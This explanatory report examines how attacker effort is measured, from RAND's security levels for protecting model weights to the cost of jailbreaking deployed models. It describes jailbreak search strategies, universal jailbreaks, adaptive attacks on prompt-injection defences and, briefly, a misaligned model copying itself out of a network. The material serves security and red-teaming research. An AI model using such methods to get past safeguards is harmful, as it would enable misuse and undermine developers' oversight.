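With the stronger second factor in place, the cheapest attack in the weight-theft tree was a $110,000 attack through the serving software. Suppose the cost of that attack halves every six months, a rate that is assumed rather than measured. After a year, the theft would cost $27,500, even with no change to the company's defenses. Bribing an insider would still cost $150,000, because cheaper tokens don't reduce the bribe an employee would demand.

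## How is attacker effort used to set protection for model weights?

A developer that wants to protect its model weights from theft has to decide which attackers to plan for. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND sorts attackers by the people, time and money they can put into one operation, and proposes a level of protection for each category.

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of its training without paying for it. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen copy is much cheaper, at less than $5 per million tokens by RAND's 2024 estimate. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

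Theft also removes the safeguards around the model. The developer's filters and monitoring run on its own servers, so they don't affect a copy running elsewhere. NTIA, a US government agency, makes this point about openly released weights, and it applies equally to stolen ones. The copy does keep any training to refuse harmful requests, because that training changes the weights, but the thief can retrain the copy to remove it. The developer can't recall the copy either. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

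### Five categories of attacker

RAND calls its categories operational capacities, numbered OC1 to OC5. The figures in the table are rough upper limits for a single operation.

| Category | People | Time | Budget | What they already have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
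| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies and similar groups | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers, such as legal cover |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

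Insiders are an exception within OC3, because a disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a crime syndicate but already has access to the company's systems.

The categories describe operations, not organisations. A capable hacker group's low-priority attacks belong in OC2, but its determined attacks could belong in OC3. RAND estimates that the leading states can carry out OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only the few operations they most want to succeed. A developer therefore has to judge both what a state could do and how much it wants the developer's model.

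Each step up the scale multiplies the budget by either ten or a hundred, so an attacker with $50 million falls into OC5 along with one that has $1 billion.

### What the experts scored

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or methods that would help someone steal weights, in nine groups:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing logins
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system
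- attacks specific to AI
- reaching protected data or networks by unusual means
- physical intrusion
- supply chain attacks
- recruiting or pressuring people

Some attack methods are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Others, such as a military takeover of the building, are available only to states.

For each vector, the experts scored the chance that an operation in each category would succeed, from 1 (up to 20 percent) to 5 (more than 80 percent) in steps of 20 percentage points. The table gives RAND's scores for five of the vectors.

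| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (deceiving staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting an unknown software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribery | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Side-channel attack | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Amateurs score above 1 on 10 of the 38 vectors. The number rises to 15 for OC2, 29 for OC3, 37 for OC4 and all 38 for OC5. The largest increase is from OC2 to OC3, the first level that includes insiders and well-funded criminals.

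Each score is the chance that one operation succeeds against an average technology company with only widely available security. If a vector targets a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the experts assumed the company had that defence. An attack counts as successful if it directly helps the thief reach the weights, even if several more steps remain.

The score combines three conditions: the company has the weakness, the attacker can exploit it, and the attacker is willing to, given the costs and risks. The low score for an armed break-in by OC4 may therefore reflect a state's reluctance to send gunmen into another country more than any difficulty getting past the guards. Attacker cost is already part of the score, but readers can't separate it from the other two conditions.

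### From a score to a security level

RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each category of attacker, OC1 to OC5. An SL3 system, for example, can likely thwart OC3 operations. The definition of SL5 is weaker, requiring only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations.

The scores help decide which measures each level requires. A measure against a given vector belongs at the lowest level whose attacker category scores above 1 on that vector.

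A side-channel attack, for example, infers secret data from physical by-products of computing, such as power use or radio emissions. It scores 1 for OC1, OC2 and OC3, so the rule requires no specific defence at SL1 to SL3. It scores 2 for OC4, so defences start at SL4, where the developer must protect the stored weights against eavesdropping and the simplest attacks that use leaked emissions. At SL5 the developer must also take advanced measures, such as adding noise and time delays.

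Bribery first scores above 1 at OC3, so a programme to detect insider threats starts at SL3. RAND warns that insiders are one of the biggest risks for a company at SL2, because that level doesn't cover them. In the weight-theft tree, such a company might strengthen its logins and software but leave bribery as the attacker's cheapest path.

The rule can't determine how strong a defence should be, so RAND chose the lists of measures by repeatedly consulting experts. The cut-off also allows for some successful attacks. An attack with a 15 percent chance of success scores 1, but if ten groups try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 80 percent.

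The levels are cumulative. At SL1, a developer mostly uses existing security products. At SL2, the developer applies standard good practice throughout the company and keeps the weights on servers, never on staff laptops. At SL3, fewer people have access to the weights, and they work through software designed to make copying difficult. At SL4, specialised hardware must enforce protection at the most critical points, because the developer no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware there. At SL5, the weights stay on a completely isolated network except when the model is in production use.

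RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Eight layers that all depend on one administrator's account would not meet the SL5 requirement.

### Where the experts disagreed

The experts mostly agreed about OC1 to OC3 and about ordinary hacking. They disagreed more about states, physical intrusion, supply chains and spying, and especially about side-channel attacks. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, including states, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

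They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights can't be secure unless the number is very low, perhaps in the low tens, while others considered restricting access that much unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

Experts also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The weights of a leading model can take up terabytes, so a limit makes copying them slow. With invented limits as an example, one terabyte would take about 12 days to leave at one megabyte a second, but more than three years at 10 kilobytes a second. This is one of the few protections for weights whose work factor anyone can calculate, although a thief might compress the file or find another way out. Some experts told RAND that such limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others said they were ineffective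 and would severely disrupt that work.

Most experts agreed that the feasibility of AI-specific attacks was very uncertain, both at the time and in the future. One such attack is model extraction, which reconstructs weights from a model's responses. It has the same five scores as side-channel attacks, so the rounded scores don't show that the experts disagreed about side channels but agreed that extraction was uncertain. A developer using the table would be wise to treat the AI-specific scores as provisional.

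### Preparing for the highest level

In 2024, RAND thought that developers could not yet reach SL5 and would probably need help from the national security community to do so. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, now wants developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the group's first draft, and it concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as measures involving buildings and chips.

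In the draft, the developer's research and training run on a network with no outside connections. Systems that handle the weights sit in separate enclaves within that network and run only approved code. A physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave is meant to prevent theft even if other measures fail. Larger transfers have to go on encrypted physical media, which could make training one model across several sites infeasible.

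Some of the necessary protections don't exist yet. Thiergart and colleagues note that makers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against. The researchers are also unsure whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, and whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against the most capable states.

The draft is meant to prevent sabotage as well as theft. It also treats a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out of the network as a kind of insider, but leaves measures specific to that threat for later versions.

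RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running trained models. The design uses data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. Its operating constraints, including limited connectivity and fixed software, would make the facilities less convenient for developers.

### Secrets small enough to remember

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's method from model weights to training techniques and other know-how that improves AI systems. Limits on data transfer do little to protect a technique that an employee can explain in conversation. The paper lists 44 attack vectors, 38 of them from the work on weights. The six new ones include former employees, people who draw secrets out of staff in conversation, and people who read a researcher's screen over their shoulder.

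Stolen weights give the thief a working model immediately. The value of a stolen training technique depends more on who steals it, because only someone with enough computing power, data and skilled engineers can use it. A thief with those resources can use the technique to improve several generations of models. A criminal without them could still sell it to someone who has them.

The study defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the same five categories of attacker. Twenty experts contributed, and the study compared their ratings of attackers' abilities with their ratings of the defences to find levels that were too weak or too strong. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on compartmentalisation, because a company can't keep all its know-how on a few guarded servers. At ISL2, staff share sensitive research only with teams that need it. At ISL4, encryption separates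 the compartments, so a spy who gets a job at the company should be able to reach only one area of research. At ISL5, no one may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and the measures include travel restrictions and on-site living quarters.

The experts again disagreed most about the expensive measures. Those from traditional cybersecurity questioned whether soundproofing and shielding against leaked emissions were worth the cost, while most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential against states. The two groups may have had different attackers in mind, even though they had the attacker categories to refer to.

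### How developers use the levels

Developers' voluntary safety policies often define the security a model needs by the attackers it should withstand. In 2024, RAND cited Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as examples of policies that match safety requirements to a model's capabilities and risks. RAND said such policies did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures, and it offered its own security levels as a rough blueprint.

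Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, but their involvement doesn't show what level either company has reached or intends to reach. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many developers may already have the measures for ISL1 and ISL2, which are mostly standard good practice.

A developer could also choose different levels for different secrets, such as SL4 for its weights and SL2 for its techniques. RAND says its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A developer that claims to meet SL3 is therefore giving its own judgement unless it also publishes an independent assessment.

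### A budget is not a price

The $1 million in the definition of OC3 is what the attacker can spend, not what the theft costs. A company at SL3 has reason to expect a $1 million operation to fail, but it can't infer from the level whether a theft would succeed for $1.5 million or $9 million. The budgets also leave out tools and access that a state has already paid for.

A single scale also hides differences between attackers. RAND acknowledges that they vary in funding, expertise, numbers, infrastructure and access, and that it simplifies these into one ranking, where each category by definition has every capacity of the ones below it. In practice, a researcher with no budget may be able to copy a file that a foreign team with $10 million would need a year to reach. RAND groups insiders with crime syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures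 only partly overlap. A company that worries about only one of them still has to pay for both sets to meet SL3.

The scale also assumes that a hostile state is foreign and wants to stay undetected. A developer would find it much harder to protect its weights from its own government, which could openly send people to the building.

The scores are also becoming outdated. RAND marked seven vectors as likely to change very rapidly, including social engineering and all five AI-specific attacks. It did not include finding unknown software flaws among them, but by 2026 AI models were finding such flaws in real products. If a lone attacker can now buy work that used to require a team, OC2's score of 2 for finding such flaws may be too low, and some protective measures may belong at a lower security level.

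The scores describe attacks on an average company, not one that has adopted the recommended measures. They help a developer choose what to defend against, but they don't measure how well the defences work. The claim that SL3's measures would stop an OC3 attack rests on expert judgement.

A developer can test part of that judgement with a red team. The SL3 benchmark includes an elite external team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code. Ten experienced people working for several months would match the labour of an OC3 operation, but they wouldn't use bribery or threats. An equivalent test of SL5 would take 1,000 people several years and cost up to $1 billion.

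## How is the cost of jailbreaking a deployed model measured?

Most tests of a model's safeguards report an attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which an attack works. This rate doesn't show how much effort the attack takes. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models asked for a defamatory article about a public figure. One complies immediately, while the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth. In a test that allows ten attempts, the success rate is 100 percent against both models, although one took ten times as much effort to jailbreak.

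The success rate also depends on what the test lets the attacker do and on the model's settings. Cisco's researchers tested 15 closed models, once with single prompts and once with conversations in which the attacker could respond to a refusal. The two tests ranked the models differently, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). Against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the success rate rose from about 18 percent with single prompts to 73 percent in conversations. Attacks on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite succeeded relatively often with single prompts but had the lowest success rate in conversations, at about 8 percent. Turning on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the success rate in conversations by 45 percentage points, according to Cisco's *proprietary problems*.

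Testers can measure the attacker's effort in queries, dollars, computation or hours of expert work. Each unit covers a different part of that effort.

### Queries

Testers can measure Irregular's cost per success in queries by dividing the average number of queries per request by the fraction of requests that succeed. In a hypothetical example, each query has a 10 percent chance of success, and the attacker moves on to the next request after succeeding or reaching a query limit.

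| Queries allowed per request | Success rate | Average queries used per request | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 65% | 6.5 | 10 |
| 50 | 99.5% | 9.9 | 10 |

The success rate rises from 10 to 99.5 percent only because the test allows more queries. The cost per success is the same in all three rows because the model is equally easy to jailbreak in each.

The average number of queries per success can still depend on the limit if some requests never work. If half of the requests in the example never work, each success takes an average of 20 queries with a limit of one, 25 with a limit of 10 and 60 with a limit of 50. A published figure therefore needs to include the limit.

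Cisco's results look less dramatic when converted into messages per success. The table assumes that every conversation takes five messages.

| Model | Success rate, single prompts | Messages per success | Success rate, conversations | Messages per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 46 | 11.16% | 45 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 36 | 24.68% | 20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | about 18% | 6 | 73% | 7 |

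Against Claude Opus 4.5, conversations succeed five times as often as single prompts, but the attacker sends about as many messages per success. Against GPT-5.4, conversations succeed nine times as often, but the attacker still sends more than half as many messages per success as with single prompts. This comparison assumes that an attacker can keep sending single prompts with the same chance of success. If some requests work only in a conversation, single prompts will never succeed for those requests, however many the attacker sends.

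A cost-discounted success rate combines effort and success in one number by giving less credit for a success that took more queries. With a discount of 10 percent for each extra query, a success on the first query counts as 1 and a success on the tenth as 0.9⁹, or 0.39. The two models in the defamation example would then have rates of 100 and 39 percent. The result depends heavily on the discount, since a discount of 1 percent would raise the more resistant model's rate to 91 percent.

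A defender can choose the discount by estimating how often a refused query gets the attacker's account closed. If each refusal has a 10 percent chance of closing the account and the attacker can't open another, the attacker has a 39 percent chance of being able to send a tenth query after nine refusals.

Some published success rates can be roughly converted into numbers of queries. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons, that chance was 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026. If repeated attempts were independent and equally likely to work, a break would take an average of 71 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra and 18 on Gemini 4 Neon. The real numbers may be lower, because the tracker found that these safeguards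 weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. They could be higher if some requests never work.

### Dollars

Counting queries doesn't measure what an attacker spends, because a query can be one line or a long document. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which works on most harmful requests in a domain and so can be reused.

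FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested the flagship models of four companies in June and July 2026. The researchers collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined into more than 100 million candidate jailbreaks. They drew 1,000 candidates at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

The candidates had to succeed on requests for help with five kinds of attack: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber. There were 72 requests of each kind. Running every candidate on every request would have cost too much, so the test had three stages.

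| Stage | Requests per domain | Share on which the candidate must work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 different ones | 50% |
| 3 | All 72 | 75% |

To count as universal for a given model and domain, a candidate jailbreak had to work on at least 54 of the domain's 72 requests.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert candidates | Average spend per jailbreak, random search |
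|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found |

Against Grok 4.5, 77 percent of the expert's candidates were universal, compared with 6 percent of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46 and 2 percent. Someone with the expert's knowledge could expect to find a universal jailbreak for either model within two or three candidates, and the queries would probably cost much less than those in the random search.

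Newer versions of a model were not always safer. Ten of the expert's candidates were universal biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, and none worked on Grok 4.5. But the random search found more universal jailbreaks overall for Grok 4.5 than for Grok 4.3.

#### Errors in judging the answers

GPT-5.4-mini judged whether each answer complied with the request, stayed relevant to it and contained enough of the harmful information. FAR.AI's red team checked 600 of these verdicts and agreed with 89 percent of them. GPT-5.4-mini counted 2.3 percent of the failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6 percent of the successful ones.

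The missed successes matter more because of the 75 percent bar. If the judge missed 23.6 percent of successes for every candidate, a jailbreak that worked on 90 percent of requests would appear to work on only about 69 percent and would fall below the bar. A jailbreak would have to work on about 98 percent of requests to reach the bar on average.

The judge did worst in biology, where it missed a third of the successes. At that rate, even a perfect jailbreak would appear to work on only 67 percent of requests. Timm and colleagues found no universal biological jailbreak for any of the four models, and some of the models' apparent strength may come from judging errors. Those errors probably aren't the whole explanation, because ten biological jailbreaks did pass the test on Grok 4.3, so the judge must have missed fewer of their successes.

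The test also didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate, so an attacker might pay for a jailbreak and get instructions that don't work. Timm and colleagues cite earlier research in which jailbreaks made models less capable, but also newer research in which this effect disappeared as models improved.

#### The cost of the first jailbreak

The average spend per jailbreak is the total cost of the search divided by the number found. For Grok 4.5, FAR.AI spent about $3,700 to find 63 jailbreaks. Most attackers need only one, and many of the 63 may be small variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what an attacker would expect to spend before finding the first universal jailbreak in a given domain.

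| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | Over $14,200 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | Over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | Over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | Over $14,200 |

The two measures can give very different figures for the same model. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain. This is an average spend, and the expected cost of the first cyber jailbreak is $206. The post also claims that $58 was enough to get harmful information in every domain, but the technical results include no universal biological jailbreak for Grok 4.5. The $58 is the average spend on a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain.

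The expected cost of the first jailbreak is the product of four numbers:

cost = price per query × queries per candidate × candidates tried × redundancy

As an invented example, suppose each query costs $0.05. The attacker first screens each candidate with 8 queries and discards it if it works on fewer than half of them. Each survivor gets 95 more queries, for a total of 103, to confirm that it works on at least 75 percent of requests. If one candidate in ten survives the screening, the attacker uses an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 queries per candidate.

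Now suppose that one candidate in 20 passes both steps, so the attacker tries 20 on average, and that the successful candidates resemble each other enough to give a redundancy of 2. The expected cost is

$0.05 × 17.5 × 20 × 2 = $35

The attacker needs at least 103 queries to distinguish a jailbreak with a true success rate of 85 percent from one with a true rate of 75 percent. This is the smallest number that lets the attacker accept the first at least 80 percent of the time and the second at most 5 percent of the time. Proving that a jailbreak is reliable can therefore take more queries than finding one that works once.

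Screening saves the attacker money. If the attacker in the example ran all 103 queries on every candidate, the cost would rise from $35 to $206. Timm and colleagues estimate that without screening, a universal jailbreak would cost $719 to $954 for Grok 4.5 and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The redundancy factor is harder to justify. Timm and colleagues correctly reason that ten variations on one technique expose a model less than ten different techniques do. But someone who draws candidates at random from a pool needs the same number of draws on average whether or not the successful ones are alike. Without this factor, the cost in the example would be $17.50. Redundancy may matter more to the developer, who could block ten similar jailbreaks with one fix.

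Another oddity is that the estimated cost falls as the standard for a universal jailbreak gets stricter, partly because a stricter standard takes fewer queries to confirm. The real cost should rise, since more reliable jailbreaks are rarer.

The ranking of the models is more dependable than the dollar amounts. Changing the screening rules moved the median estimate across the five domains from $120 to $925 for Grok 4.5, and from $285 to $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Under every rule, Grok 4.5 was cheaper to jailbreak than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were the strongest models.

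All these figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they leave out the labour of building one. The launch post says they are "not a price anyone would pay on a market". They apply only to the versions tested, and both OpenAI and Google have released newer models since.

#### What "over $14,200" means

When a search finds no jailbreak, the tester can calculate only a lower bound on the cost. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 candidates at random and none works. If 3 in every 1,000 candidates worked, the chance of finding none would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The tester can therefore be 95 percent confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 work, so an attacker would need more than 333 draws on average. Multiplying 333 by the cost of testing a candidate gives the lower bound in dollars.

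The bound applies to the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. If 3 in 1,000 candidates work, an attacker has a 26 percent chance of finding one within the first 100 draws. Timm and colleagues therefore make too strong a claim when they write that an attacker "will have to spend at least" $14,200.

The bound also depends on how many candidates the tester tried. For the same model, 10,000 failed candidates would give a bound ten times as high as 1,000 would. A developer could therefore publish a high bound by running a long search with weak attacks.

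Timm and colleagues add the condition that a universal jailbreak exists. If the pool contains none, an attacker could search all of it and find nothing. FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), omits this condition and puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak above $14,200.

Most importantly, the bound covers only random draws from this pool of candidates. The pool excludes adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs or adjusts for a particular defence. Timm and colleagues left them out because they cost more to run, but acknowledged that they can be especially effective against the most robust models. In an attack tree, random search would be only one branch below an OR node, so a lower bound on its cost is not a lower bound on the cost of jailbreaking the model.

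The bound also doesn't show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol costs more to jailbreak, because it is the same for both. It is also the same whether or not the attacker screens candidates, although screening should make a failed search much cheaper. The bound therefore looks more like an upper limit on what the test could measure than a separate estimate for each model.

FAR.AI's headline claim of a more than hundredfold gap comes from comparing this bound with the $58 average spend on Grok 4.5. When both figures are expected costs of the first jailbreak, the bound is 139 times the cost for Grok 4.5 in the chemical domain and 69 times in the cyber domain. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the ratios are 46 and 24. The gap is still large and could be larger, because $14,200 is only a lower bound.

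### Computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure an attacker's effort by the number of arithmetic operations the attack requires, because the price of the same computation changes over time. They estimate that a model with N parameters, or weights, needs about 2N operations for each token it processes. They add up the operations for every model used in the attack, including any model that rewrites the prompts and the one that judges the answers.

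A risk-compute curve shows the share of harmful requests on which the attacker has succeeded after each amount of computation. The compute to 50 percent risk is the amount of computation at which the curve reaches half of the requests. A model whose curve rises later takes more computation to break, even if its curve ends at the same height as another model's.

The experiments used three kinds of attack, each with up to ten steps per request. Template attacks put the request into a ready-made prompt. Rewriting attacks have another model revise the prompt after each refusal. Gradient-based attacks calculate which changes to the prompt are most likely to work, which requires the model's weights. The table gives the compute to 50 percent risk, in trillions of operations, for three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen2.5.

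| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion | Increase from smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 | 20 times |
| Rewriting | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 | 2.5 times |
| Template | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 2.8 times |

Success rates reflect little of the extra computation needed to jailbreak the largest model. Template attacks succeeded on 99 percent of requests to the smallest model and 94 percent of requests to the largest, but breaking half of the requests took almost three times as much computation on the largest model as on the smallest.

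The 20-fold increase gives little protection because template attacks still cost the least. An attacker would use a template against the largest model, at 2.8 times the cost of using one against the smallest. Lengthening PGP's keys had the same problem in Schneier's example.

Part of the increase also comes from running a larger model. The largest has 14 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each token takes 14 times as many operations even if the model is no better at refusing. Computation rises less for template attacks, partly because much of it is used to run the judge, which stays the same size. Computation is therefore better for estimating an attacker's expenses than for judging how well a model resists jailbreaking.

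The effect of safety training also depended on the attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared the open-weight model Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training. The extra training raised the compute needed to succeed on half of the requests by 16 percent for template attacks and 43 percent for rewriting attacks. But it made the model more vulnerable to gradient-based attacks, which never succeeded on half of the requests against the original model but did so against the safety-trained version after 189 trillion operations. A model can also lose protection during later training. For Tulu 3, another open-weight model, template attacks needed 52 trillion operations to succeed on half of the requests after an early stage of training, but only 26 trillion after the final stage.

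Ehghaghi and colleagues recorded the cost as infinite when an attack didn't succeed on half of the requests within ten steps. Like FAR.AI's lower bound, the infinite value reflects the limit of the test, since an attacker could continue past ten steps.

For 200 requests on one model, the gradient-based attacks took 3 to 10 hours on a single graphics processor, or about one to three minutes per request. At an assumed rent of $1 an hour, each request cost five cents or less. The attacked models are much smaller than the ones FAR.AI tested, though, and they lack the extra filters that companies can put around a hosted model.

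Outsiders usually can't calculate how much computation an attack on a closed model takes, because they don't know the model's number of parameters. An attacker who uses the model through the developer's service pays by the token, so dollars are a more useful unit.

### Expert hours

Skilled jailbreakers are scarce, and their time may cost more than their queries. In the December talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported how long jailbreaks took in AISI's tests. Jailbreaking a model took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Over six months, the time for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours, a 42-fold increase. AISI still found a jailbreak for every system it tested.

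At the wage of $100 an hour assumed earlier, 10 minutes of work costs about $17 and 7 hours costs $700. A single amateur with RAND's OC1 budget of $1,000 could afford even the 7 hours, if they could find an expert willing to do the work. Someone who can't hire an expert might need far longer than 7 hours, or might never succeed.

Davies attributes the increase in time to developers' investment in safeguards, and reports that scores on capability tests explained only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. The increase therefore doesn't seem to come from models becoming more capable. The differences between topics fit Davies's explanation, because developers have put much of their investment in safeguards into preventing biological misuse.

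Hours are hard to compare across dates because testers also improve. If testers in the later round knew more techniques than those in the earlier one, the 42-fold increase in hours understates how much stronger the safeguards became. Testers already familiar with a developer's safeguards would also need less time to jailbreak its newer models than a newcomer would, so their hours would understate how well those models resist newcomers.

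In the formula M + wL + pK from the first section, FAR.AI's dollar figures cover part of M, the money spent on the attack, and AISI's hours cover L, the labour. The two can't simply be added, because an expert probably needs fewer queries than a random search, but they show that labour can be the larger part of the cost. FAR.AI's expected cost of $102 for a chemical jailbreak of Grok 4.5 would double if the attacker also paid for one hour of skilled work. Neither figure includes pK, the cost of the risk of being caught.

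The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has proposed rating jailbreaks without any of these units. Its draft, described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, scores a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on how easy it is to discover and how easy it is to deploy. It also scores how much the jailbreak adds to what the attacker could already do, and how widely it works. A jailbreak that helps an attacker no more than existing tools do gets a 0 for capability gain, however easy it was to find.

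Including the gain is an advantage over the four units, which measure only what the attacker spends. But a defender can't compare such a score with an attacker's budget, because the difference between scores of 1 and 2 could be $100 or $100,000. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the draft before then.

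## Why is the cost of attacking a model so hard to pin down?

Nobody can calculate the least effort needed to jailbreak a deployed model, so every published cost comes from an attack somebody has tried. A better attack can lower that cost without any change to the model. Each attacker's cost also depends on how many people share the attack, which other models they could use instead, and how useful the answers are.

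### The best attack so far

A model's safeguards, unlike a random password, have no computable work factor, because no theory predicts how many texts would get past them or how long an attacker would need to find one. Suppose a tester spends $5,000 to find a jailbreak. For someone with the tester's knowledge, the cheapest jailbreak then costs at most $5,000, but it might cost only $50.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed that a weak test can make a defence look much stronger than it is. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material a model reads, which the model follows against its user's or operator's wishes. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero. Tests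 of such defences typically use a fixed list of known attacks, or a general-purpose automated attack with little computation. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks, tailoring each one to the defence, and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences.

Against two defences that add to the model's prompt, for example, known attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time and adaptive attacks more than 95 percent. Against a model specially trained to resist injections, adaptive attacks raised the success rate from 2 to 96 percent. Four of the defences were detectors, separate models that screen for attacks, and even the most resistant failed 71 percent of the time. Another defence relied on a hidden check. Adaptive attacks beat it 76 percent of the time when attackers didn't know about the check and 95 percent when they did, so secrecy gave little protection.

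Automated attacks can also miss weaknesses that people find. Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of tasks and defences, the participants together succeeded in every case, while an automated search succeeded in 69 percent. An estimate based only on the automated search would have had no cost for almost a third of these cases. The cost can't be read from the competition results either, because one person working alone would probably have succeeded less often than 500 people did together.

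Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computation because they wanted to know whether anyone could break each defence, not how hard it would be. The attacker must also pay for the search that produces a better attack, so raising the success rate from 1 to 95 percent doesn't make an attack 95 times cheaper. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt costs $0.10 and developing an adaptive attack costs $500. If repeated attempts are independent, a known attack that works 1 percent of the time costs an average of $10 per success. An adaptive attack that works 95 percent of the time costs about $0.11 per success after the initial $500, so it is cheaper only for someone who wants more than about 50 successes.

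They also argue that if a cluster of graphics processors can break a defence in a day, the defence is not secure in the way a cipher is. This is the right standard for a claim that nobody can break the defence, but a defender worried about amateurs could accept less. At the $1 per processor-hour assumed earlier, 100 processors would cost $2,400 a day, which is more than the $1,000 budget of RAND's lowest category of attacker. But that protection lasts only until someone finds a cheaper attack or shares the result. As Nasr and colleagues put it, a test can at best "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

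### Finding a jailbreak and reusing it

Suppose someone spends $20,000 to find a universal jailbreak and shares it with 1,000 people (again, invented figures). The discovery cost averages $20 per person if all of them use it before the developer patches it, but $400 if only 50 do. Conventional exploits also have separate development and marginal costs, but a jailbreak is often just text, so sharing it costs almost nothing.

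Many jailbreaks need little skill to reuse. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects 28 of them from bug reports, government testers and published research. Each is a fixed template that works on any question, although some also encode the question. None requires another model.

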